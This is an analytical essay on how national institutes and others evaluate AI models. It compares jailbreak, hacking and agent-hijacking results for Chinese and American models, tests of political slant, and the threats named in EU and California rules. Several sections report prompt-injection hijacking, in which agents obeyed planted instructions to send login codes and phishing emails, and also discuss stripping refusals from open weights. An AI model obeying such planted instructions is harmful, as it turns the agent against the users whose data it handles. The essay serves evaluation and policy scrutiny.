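None of these studies tested a state programme. A public study probably never will, because the people who know what such a programme can already do are unlikely to publish that baseline.

Barnett and Thiergart suggest that sophisticated attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to extract dangerous help from a model no better than they are. That would justify the zero for model B in the state row. They expect this to change once models exceed human abilities or make dangerous work cheap to automate. Such automation may appeal even to a state that has many experts, because it could add the equivalent of a thousand more.

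Anthropic judged the terms of the formula separately for Mythos 5. It thought that a capable state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not think that such states were making this a priority. A company can investigate access by attacking its own defences, but an intelligence service is better placed to know how many would try. If Anthropic is wrong about how many would try, its low estimate of the overall risk is harder to defend, even if all its tests were right.

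### GLM-5.2 with and without filters

An attacker's access matters as much as skill, because it determines which version of a model the attacker can use. For example, in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, CAISI tested the American models in two configurations to measure both how capable the models were and how well their safeguards worked.

For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters, which reduced refusals and let it measure the most the models could do. For the safeguard tests, it used the public versions of those models, with the filters on. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and added no filters for either set of tests. Every model kept the refusals its developer had trained into it.

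| Version | CAISI's use of it | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| American model, outer filters off | Capability tests | Insiders, some approved users, perhaps thieves |
| American model, outer filters on | Safeguard tests | Any customer |
| GLM-5.2 as published | Both kinds of test | Anyone |
| GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed | None | Anyone with some technical skill |

The main hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%. By these scores the American models look more dangerous, and they probably are if the attacker is a thief or a rogue employee.

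The comparison is incomplete for ordinary customers. The American models' scores come from versions those customers couldn't use, and CAISI published no ExploitBench scores for the filtered public versions. It did count how many steps the public versions completed on ten of the tasks before they refused or a filter stopped them. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse on any of the ten.

The model was much stricter when the bad intention was obvious. It refused most of the 30 requests CAISI gave it with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. An attacker who announces the plan would therefore be refused more often than one who presents each step as routine technical work. Hall found the same weakness when he hid authoritarian projects inside ordinary coding jobs.

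On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored only whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct. A confident wrong answer would therefore count against the model's safeguards, even though it might not help an attacker.

CAISI treats these refusal results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only prompting and not a version with the refusals removed. The results therefore apply to an attacker who can download a model but can't or doesn't bother to alter it. That fits some novices, but not a skilled team, which could probably remove most of the refusals cheaply, as with Z.ai's newer model.

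CAISI could fill this gap by removing the model's refusals and rerunning the same tests. Defenders would learn from the score what a moderately competent criminal could get from the model, which seems more useful than knowing how often it refuses a blunt request. The weights had already been public for a month when NIST released the assessment on 17 July.

### Kimi K3 and the American models

CAISI and UK AISI were quicker with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

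Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for leading American models, which the institutes didn't name. GLM-5.2 scored three points higher than in CAISI's own assessment, so small differences on this benchmark probably don't mean much, but the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is far too large to explain that way. The American models also achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

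The institutes also ran the models against a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable models had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

One success in ten attempts happens to match the pass mark in Gekker and colleagues' hypothetical power-station test, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulation was also easier than a real break-in because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone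 has given it access.

Shen presents the results as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open-weight models. They are reassuring if the worry is that China has overtaken the United States in AI for hacking, but much less so if the worry is criminals, because the institutes again switched off the American models' outer filters. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to defeat those filters to use the model as tested, when it scored 76.2%. The same criminal could use Kimi K3, which scored 32.2%, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks and its weights would soon be public.

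The missing number is the score an American model would get through an ordinary account. If it is above 32.2%, the American model is the bigger worry whether the attacker is a criminal or a state. If it is below, the ranking reverses for criminals, as it did with models A and B.

The comparison between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 depends less on the attacker assumed. People can download and alter both models, and Kimi K3 did better on both tests. It is probably the more dangerous of the two in the hands of almost any hacker, whatever one assumes about hackers' numbers or motives.

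### How long the lead lasts

Closed models don't keep their lead in capability for long. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models and finds them four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A criminal who can't get past an American model's filters today may be able to download a similar model in half a year, while a state that has stolen the weights doesn't have to wait.

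UK AISI also grades its shorter tasks by the skill a person would need to complete them. Of the 70 tasks in this comparison, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier.

This is close to a test organised by attacker, but the grades describe the task, not the person using the model. A model that completes an expert-level task saves time for an expert who could have done it anyway, but adds little else. It could help a novice a great deal if the novice knows what to ask for. Measuring uplift would require a trial with people at each level. The expert level would also need more than eight tasks, since each task changes that level's score by 12.5 percentage points.

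### The number who would try

Neither the laboratory trials nor the hacking tests measure how many people would attack, although doubling that number adds as much expected harm as doubling the uplift. Price gives a small clue to the number. UK AISI put the cost of one long run against the simulated network at about $85 for either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. The difference wouldn't matter to a state, but it might to a petty criminal who wants to try a hundred small companies.

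Testing can't settle who would attack or how much harm they would do, and a single verdict that a model is safe doesn't show the estimates behind it. Evaluators could at least report results separately for each type of attacker. A report could give the uplift for novices, for skilled teams and, where anyone can estimate it, for states, and specify which version of the model each group could access. Readers in Washington, Beijing or Nairobi could then apply their own estimates of the attackers and harm they face.

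It would also show which gaps in the evidence can wait. METR suggests relying on benchmarks when a model comes out and running thorough trials about twice a year, with the developer tightening its safeguards if a trial finds a problem. That could work for a hosted model like A if the danger in the meantime is tolerable. As METR acknowledges, it doesn't work for a release that can't be reversed. For a model like B, the trial with novices would have to happen before the weights are released and be large enough to detect a very small effect.

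## Whether tests of foreign models measure security or politics

Tests of uplift and hacking skill measure what an attacker could do with a model. A hospital or bank choosing a model also needs to know whether it can rely on the product. CAISI has published trust evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, when it reported on three from DeepSeek. Critics have accused CAISI of passing off trade policy as security research.

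That first evaluation tested for jailbreaks, agent hijacking and political narratives. An American model can fail a jailbreak or hijacking test for the same reasons as a Chinese one, but CAISI designed the political narratives test around one government.

### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

For the jailbreak test, CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests, disguised with a common jailbreaking technique, and counted how many they answered. NIST reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94%, while the American reference models answered 8%. The American models in the evaluation were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

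*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights. Nobody can download GPT-5 or Opus 4, so CAISI must have used hosted versions, whose filters may account for part of the gap in how easily the models were hacked.

CAISI ran early hijacking experiments with AgentDojo, software from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings, including a workplace and a bank, and gives the agent tools to use in them. The tester assigns an ordinary task, hides an instruction in something the agent will read, and checks whether the agent obeys it. CAISI tried this on an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the method itself wasn't invented to make Chinese models look bad.

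Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In one attack, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to Ticong. In another, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model wrote none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

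The ratio of 12 is fragile because the American models' failure rates are so low. If those models had failed twice as often, the ratio would have dropped to 6 without any change in DeepSeek. The percentages are more useful to a buyer, because an agent that tries to give away login codes in more than a third of attacks isn't fit to handle them, however its competitors perform.

### The questions about China

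The narratives benchmark had 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. Government officials probably wrote at least some of them. NIST says CAISI built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Two months earlier, Reuters had described a project in which State and Commerce Department officials gave models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English (The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*). The officials scored whether a model engaged with each question and how closely its answer followed Beijing's talking points. The story doesn't mention CAISI's benchmark, but the project's design is very similar.

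CAISI measures the share of the party's talking points on each question that a model's answer agrees with, then averages those shares across questions. A model could score 25% by agreeing with every talking point on a quarter of the questions, or with a quarter of the talking points on every question. Users would probably find the second pattern harder to notice.

NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Ticong reports that V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models scored 2–3%. V3.1 therefore reached the fourfold ratio only in Chinese. In English it was about twice as likely as the American models to repeat a talking point, a difference of only 2 or 3 percentage points.

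The American models may have scored above zero partly because they learn from some of the same text. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. A party talking point in an answer is therefore weak evidence that the developer put it there on purpose.

In November 2025 CAISI ran the test again on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI reports that it scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since testing V3.1, and it warns that the old and new scores aren't comparable. The rise from V3.1's 12% to 26% therefore doesn't show that Chinese censorship doubled in two months. If the new questions touched on more sensitive subjects, every model's score could rise even if no model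 had changed.

Scores from the new set can still be compared with each other. On that set, Kimi K2 Thinking did about as badly in Chinese as R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. V3.1 came out about three months after R1-0528 and was less censored. These results complicate the claim, in the government memo that Reuters saw, that each new version of the Chinese models showed more signs of censorship.

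### What CAISI reported in 2026

CAISI's later assessments of Chinese models cover fewer questions of trust:

| Models and date of publication | Jailbreaks | Hijacking | Party narratives | Running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No | No | No | Yes |
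| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI), July 2026 | No | No | No | No |

The published results for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no narratives test, and CAISI gives no reason. It may have run the test without publishing the results, as happened for months with its early results on R1. Or it may have had less time, or decided that hacking mattered more. Leaving the test out makes the later assessments easier to defend against charges of propaganda, but Remler, who wants a censorship test within 72 hours of every major release, would count it as a failure.

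In 2025 CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left in that comparison after CAISI excluded those that performed much worse or cost much more per token. An agency that only wanted to promote American products would have had little reason to publish the 2026 result.

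According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. CAISI's estimate therefore seems better, though part of the gap may come from its choice of tasks.

The hijacking results changed too. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on HijackEval, its own private test, in which an agent works with simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place, CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the strongest of 31 publicly available attacks, then measured that attack on another set. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

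CAISI then used software that generates new attacks and adapts them to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted more of these attacks than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American models. The test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place for the attack, with five runs, so the comparison is rough.

A model that resists public attacks may still be vulnerable to others, because its developer can train it against any attack that has been published. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and more capable models weren't always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on less robust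 ones, but the reverse was less common. An evaluator comparing Chinese and American models would therefore do well to start with attacks that have beaten the most robust model available.

Even with those limits, GLM-5.2's result makes it hard to treat hijacking as a general weakness of Chinese AI. In June 2026, Remler still cited DeepSeek's 12-fold figure in his case against Chinese systems, though that figure described one developer's models from 2025.

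### Eric Hartford's objections

Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored models, published a furious reply to CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the evaluation a "hit piece" meant to protect American companies. Hartford acknowledges that he has a stake in open models. His more specific complaints are worth checking against what CAISI did.

He objects to CAISI's private benchmarks because outsiders can't reproduce them. This is only partly fair, since the evaluation also used public benchmarks, and keeping some tests private prevents developers from training on the questions. V4 Pro did relatively worse on several tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. The objection is stronger for political questions, because somebody has to decide which statements about Tibet are misleading, whereas code can be checked by running it. Outsiders can't check those decisions without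 seeing the scoring key. CAISI could publish half of the narratives questions with their scoring keys and replace them in the next round.

Hartford also asks why CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon, since open models tend to have weaker safeguards wherever they come from. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss. Hartford calls the larger version "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but that seems inconsistent with the published average. If the 8% is a simple average over all four American models, gpt-oss can't have answered more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. A different jailbreak might have succeeded more often.

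One model is still a small sample. The security tests of GLM-5.2 included only closed American models and only open Chinese ones, so the results can't separate the effects of nationality and openness.

Hartford blames DeepSeek's poor jailbreak score on a smaller budget for safety training, and he may be right. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If so, the weakness was an ordinary engineering problem, but a company that had already installed the original R1 would still have to fix that weakness.

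Hartford's most serious charge is that CAISI blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and running the weights on one's own computer, which doesn't. NIST's key findings include nothing about DeepSeek collecting data, so Hartford is right that CAISI presented no evidence of spying or backdoors. But CAISI tested downloaded weights, so its tests didn't depend on confusing the two uses. The charge applies much better to Commerce Secretary Lutnick's general warning about relying on foreign AI.

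Hartford invites readers to run the model locally and see that it sends nothing over the network. That would be a good check on a chatbot but a weak one on an agent with access to email, because a stranger who hijacks the agent can still make it send out passwords, even if it runs on a hospital's own server.

Where a model runs seems to affect its political answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to measure how far each model's answers differed from those of a comparison group. DeepSeek-R1 stood out in all ten categories, but a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service, AWS, did not.

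Moving a model to an American server may not remove the slant. Other researchers have found censorship in locally run copies of R1. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with Chinese government positions in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and measures the effect of strengthening and weakening it on answers to 30 neutrally worded questions. A filter on DeepSeek's website couldn't produce a pattern inside the model. The AWS copy may have had different settings or instructions, so a buyer should test the exact version it plans to use.

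### Biases that American models may share

Hartford's complaint that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias is harder to answer. CAISI measured how often those models repeated Beijing's narratives but published no comparable measurement for Washington's.

The audit also included 100 questions on politically sensitive American subjects. Every model scored low, including both versions of R1, and none differed significantly from the comparison group. But most models in that group came from Western developers, and the method would not detect a pro-American slant if they all shared it.

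The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that DeepSeek-V3 shares a preference for escalation with some American models. It gave DeepSeek more than 400 crisis scenarios based on a database of military disputes between states, and compared its advice with that of seven other models. The opening of CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* likens DeepSeek's preference for escalation to that of "other Chinese LLMs". In the results, DeepSeek's preferences resembled those of the Chinese model Qwen2, but also those of Google's Gemini and a small Llama model from Meta. GPT-4o and Claude were less hawkish.

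All the models also gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. On CSIS's other subjects, which included alliances and intervention, DeepSeek didn't stand out. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they illustrate how much the conclusion depends on which models are compared. If CSIS had tested only DeepSeek and Qwen2, hawkishness would have looked like a trait of Chinese models, and an American official using Gemini might have seen no reason to worry.

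The choice of American models also matters. MeriTalk (2025) noted that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language. In July 2025, after its owner, Elon Musk, announced changes to the model, Grok began endorsing Hitler. A supplier can therefore change a model's politics without any censorship law, and a test that looks only for Beijing's talking points wouldn't detect the change.

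The same gap affects CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects such as the Uyghurs. According to Lawfare, CrowdStrike acknowledged that other models may also have trigger words. Finding them in an American model would take a tester as suspicious of its developer as CrowdStrike was of DeepSeek.

Chinese researchers have made a similar complaint about Western tests. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, describes two benchmarks that Chinese developers often cite, C-Eval and CMMLU, whose creators wanted to correct an imbalance towards Western languages and values. C-Eval's creators say that English benchmarks favour knowledge of the places that produced them. The Chinese benchmarks also reflect a view of the correct way for a model to discuss China's political system. An American model could lose marks on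 a question about that system for an answer that CAISI would accept. These benchmarks test knowledge, so they are closer to a school exam than to a search for foreign influence, but they still score responses against an official answer.

### Tests written in Taiwan's, Estonia's and Slovakia's interests

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty. All six Chinese models failed. MiniMax M2 did best, with 5 out of 10 in Chinese and 6 out of 10 in English, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-R1 got nothing right in either language. R1's written reasoning included a reminder to convey the One China principle. Some questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", returned only a server error message, which suggests a filter outside the model.

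The benchmark is good evidence that these models follow Beijing's position on Taiwan, but its pass mark is also based on a position. An examiner in Beijing could agree about what the models wrote and still reverse many of the marks.

Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek with Russia as well as China in mind. It asked about Estonia's security and the war in Ukraine, and concluded that the model hides important information and inserts Chinese propaganda (*Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*). When asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, DeepSeek devoted about 80% of its answer to China's official talking points, although the question hadn't mentioned China. It wouldn't say whether Russia had committed crimes in Bucha, and it avoided discussing a Chinese ambassador's remark that former Soviet republics lack effective status under international law.

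An American tester would have had little reason to ask about that ambassador, though the subject matters a great deal in Tallinn. But the service presents only selected answers and doesn't report how often the model responds this way. The service also infers from those answers that Beijing aims to distort Western opinion. The answers are consistent with that aim, but also with a model that learned political caution for the domestic market and applies it abroad.

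The Slovak research institute CEIAS turned the Estonian idea into a larger experiment. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) describes 40 questions, on subjects from food to surveillance, which it asked about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. It put them to four Chinese models, first in English and then in Mandarin. Claude scored each answer from 0, for one that stayed on the subject, to 3, for one that barely addressed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. The table gives the share of answers scoring at least 2 on the ten most sensitive topics:

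| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The topic triggered these answers more than the country did. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon moved on to China's peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party. When asked about Taiwanese food, Qwen began by saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. People in Canberra, Nairobi and perhaps even Beijing could consider these replies failures, whatever they think of the party, because the models didn't answer the question.

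CEIAS acknowledges that it asked each question once, relied mainly on an AI judge, and used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts, some of which may add instructions. It also tested no American model, so it has no figure for how often Claude or GPT would bring up China, or the United States, without being asked. An academic study that CEIAS summarises did include Western models. Across 145 politically sensitive questions, they refused 0–3% of the time, while Chinese models refused 30–60%.

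Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded *Guided Intelligence*, a study of Chinese models and the products other companies build on them. Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies and found none completely free of what they call Chinese information guidance, the steering of opinion through what an answer includes and omits. Developers who had tried to remove it found it difficult. The study is qualitative, and "completely free" is a demanding standard that the American models in the *Nature* study might also fail.

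CEPA summarises an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome, which asked six models from several countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Seven questions are too few for a reliable rate, but an auditor who tested only in English or looked only for Beijing's narratives would have missed the problem.

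### Which findings survive a change of evaluator

Evaluators in several countries agree that many Chinese models repeat the party's positions more than American ones do. Most of these evaluators work for governments or institutes with reasons to distrust Beijing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Sources with the opposite interest provide better confirmation. Under China's own standard, companies are supposed to keep their models within political limits, and Hartford accepts that DeepSeek sometimes echoes the government's views and denies only that this is a security problem.

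The size of the slant found in one test can't be assumed to hold in another. CAISI measured 7% for one Kimi model in English and CEIAS measured 41% for a later one, but they used different questions and definitions of failure. The effect of language is more consistent. Both found clearly more slant in Chinese than in English for most of the models they tested, with Qwen as the exception in CEIAS's experiment. A buyer should therefore test a model in the languages its customers use, even if its English score is low.

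Sources outside the US government also support the finding that DeepSeek's models were vulnerable to jailbreaks in 2025. Colville and colleagues found that older Qwen models and DeepSeek could be tricked into giving dangerous information, and that several Chinese models were easier to jailbreak in English than in Chinese. Hartford agrees that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than the most heavily protected American ones. The exact gap of 94% to 8% applies only to one technique and one set of models.

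The hijacking gap is less settled. CAISI's percentages for DeepSeek are large enough that small changes in method probably wouldn't reverse the result, and anyone with the weights could try similar attacks. But GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack, which counts against extending the finding to Chinese models as a group. Later results from the same evaluator didn't support the claim that American models are cheaper, and CSIS found Gemini just as hawkish as DeepSeek.

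None of these studies shows that American models are free of their own government's or owner's slant. The easiest way to find out would be to use the CEIAS method on them. A tester could ask Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok the same 40 questions about the same countries and count how often the answer turns into a defence of the United States. People from several countries could score the answers, so that no American model has to judge American models.

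## Who decides which threats are tested

A threat usually gets tested only if someone with access to the model wants to know about it. Nobody has an obvious duty to ask American models those 40 questions. Those models fall outside CAISI's mandate on foreign influence, and an American developer has little reason to pay for evidence that its own product is slanted.

A developer working alone has all the access, decides which attacker the tests assume, sees every result and chooses most of its outside reviewers. People who think it has picked the wrong attacker can complain, but they can't make it run another test.

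When a national institute chooses which threats to test, the choice belongs to a government, which voters can at least replace. The institute may also know more than a company does about real attackers, since it can draw on national security information, as CEPA points out. But it needs access to the company's model to run the tests. In 2023 eight developers agreed to let the British institute check their products before launch, but The Logic reported that the institute then had trouble getting access.

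### The threats that two laws name

A law can take part of the choice away from companies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
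- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The last of these probably explains why manipulation appears in OpenAI's compliance document.

Signatories must also look for other risks. The code's examples include discrimination, harm to democratic processes and concentration of power, so it is closer to the critics' concerns than Anthropic's or OpenAI's main framework. But each company decides which of these risks its own model poses, and a risk counts only if it is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. If a model's safeguards failed in Swahili and the victims were all in Kenya, the failure would probably not qualify.

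The code is unusually specific about who might steal a model. Companies must prepare for a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They must also prepare for insiders, including senior managers and the model itself. They need to prepare for foreign states only if they expect those states to attack.

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) names fewer threats. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyber-attack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control.

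California's definition doesn't cover a cyber-attack in which a criminal closely directs the model, however much damage the attack does. The EU code would cover the model's help if the attack was large and sophisticated enough. California leaves out manipulation altogether.

It also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", an exemption that legislators added by amendment, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A state probably has little power over the federal government anyway, but the exemption leaves out one of the actors that critics suspect most. The Minab strike might not have counted even without the exemption, because if a human approved the target, the model did none of the three things.

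Both laws let companies do much of the measuring and set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In Europe, companies must justify those thresholds to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the code. The AI Office sees each company's full framework, but the public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. California makes large developers publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but lets them black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger national security.

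The EU code gives outsiders a better way to challenge a company's choices. For most new models, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The companies normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. However, they write the criteria for selecting the evaluators.

California's list will be harder to update. From January 2027, a state department will recommend changes each year to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but its review won't include the definition of catastrophic risk.

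### How the international network chooses its subjects

The international network of institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has an institute but isn't a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* announced the change and the UK's new role as coordinator.

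The network seems to choose its subjects by discussion. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a meeting in San Diego where members and people from industry listed unsettled questions. Institutes then wrote papers on some of them, with Singapore covering the testing of whole AI systems, Canada covering disclosure, and France covering priorities when resources are short. After a meeting in Seoul in July, the members planned to turn to AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Neither account mentions a vote or a way for a country outside the network to propose a subject.

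So far the members have agreed mostly on method. They want evaluators to state their objectives, report uncertainty, and consider different languages, as the members' own multilingual exercise did. They have not settled whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing measured could lead to real harm, which comes close to leaving open whether a test needs a threat model at all. Ten governments with different fears can probably agree on how to report uncertainty more easily than on who the adversaries are. They also have their own aims, and CAISI has promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

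The partnership between Britain and the United States goes further, because the two governments agree on particular threats and test for them. UK AISI and CAISI quickly assessed Kimi K3's hacking skills, which shows that two allies can move fast when the model comes from neither country. A joint test of American models for political slant would strain the partnership more.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the UK and US institutes should share some kinds of information with the international network of AI safety institutes, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Kenya's institute could then help write a test without seeing everything the UK and US institutes learned from it.

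Cooperation with China would be harder, and China is building its own organisation. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that, the day after Kimi K3's launch, Xi Jinping promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World AI Cooperation Organization. If that body starts testing models, some countries may receive two sets of results, each based on a different list of adversaries.

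But rivals can already share a test if it is public. ExploitBench, the hacking benchmark that the two institutes used on Kimi K3, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. A Chinese institute could run it on Kimi K3 and compare its score with the two institutes' score. It couldn't easily check the American models' scores, because it would need access to those models with their outer filters off. Qiao and colleagues call for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", and lack of access to closed models may be the biggest obstacle to that.

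The table compares the arrangements, with a row for each law.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the threats | Who sees the full results | Who can contest the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The company | The company and reviewers it accepts | Outsiders can only criticise |
| National institute | The government | The government, and often the developer | Ministers and legislators |
| EU code | Its drafters, for four risks; the company, for the rest | The company and, on request, the AI Office | The AI Office; outside evaluators, by publishing their own tests |
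| California's SB 53 | The legislature; the company sets thresholds | The company | The legislature, by amending the law |
| International network | Member institutes | Members, as far as they share | Member institutes |

A country that relies on imported models and is outside the network has no formal say in any row of the table. The EU code gives it a limited way to raise risks, because signatories must consider risks that the AI Office, or an international body the office has endorsed for this purpose, brings to their attention.

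### What private tests hide

It is difficult for outsiders to contest a test they can't read. Canada's institute explains the reasons for secrecy in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation department (ISED). Developers can train on any questions that evaluators release and use them to generate similar ones, so evaluators may have to hold back a large part of each test. A test about weapons can also contain instructions for making them, and a published set of jailbreaks would help attackers.

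Evaluators can say which attacker a test assumes, such as a novice with an ordinary account, without revealing its questions or any dangerous instructions. Political tests are harder to make public. If CAISI published its whole scoring key, critics could challenge it, but developers could also train their models to avoid exactly the statements it lists.

Canada's institute suggests disclosing different amounts to different audiences. The public would learn how the evaluators built and checked the test, and perhaps see some invented examples, while trusted bodies could see more. This would help a British official check an American test, but it would help a Chinese developer or a critic of the Pentagon much less, because the trusted bodies would be mainly governments, their institutes and independent overseers.

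Evaluators also have to keep their questions secret from the company they are testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets poorly. Private questions sent to a hosted model normally pass through the developer's computers. The EU code forbids signatories to train on such questions without permission, but an evaluator would find it hard to prove that a company had broken this rule.

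Secrecy can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a client who wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished flaws. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten would cost up to $1 million, and the test would lose much of its value once the flaws became public.

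### How a state could exploit an evaluator's access

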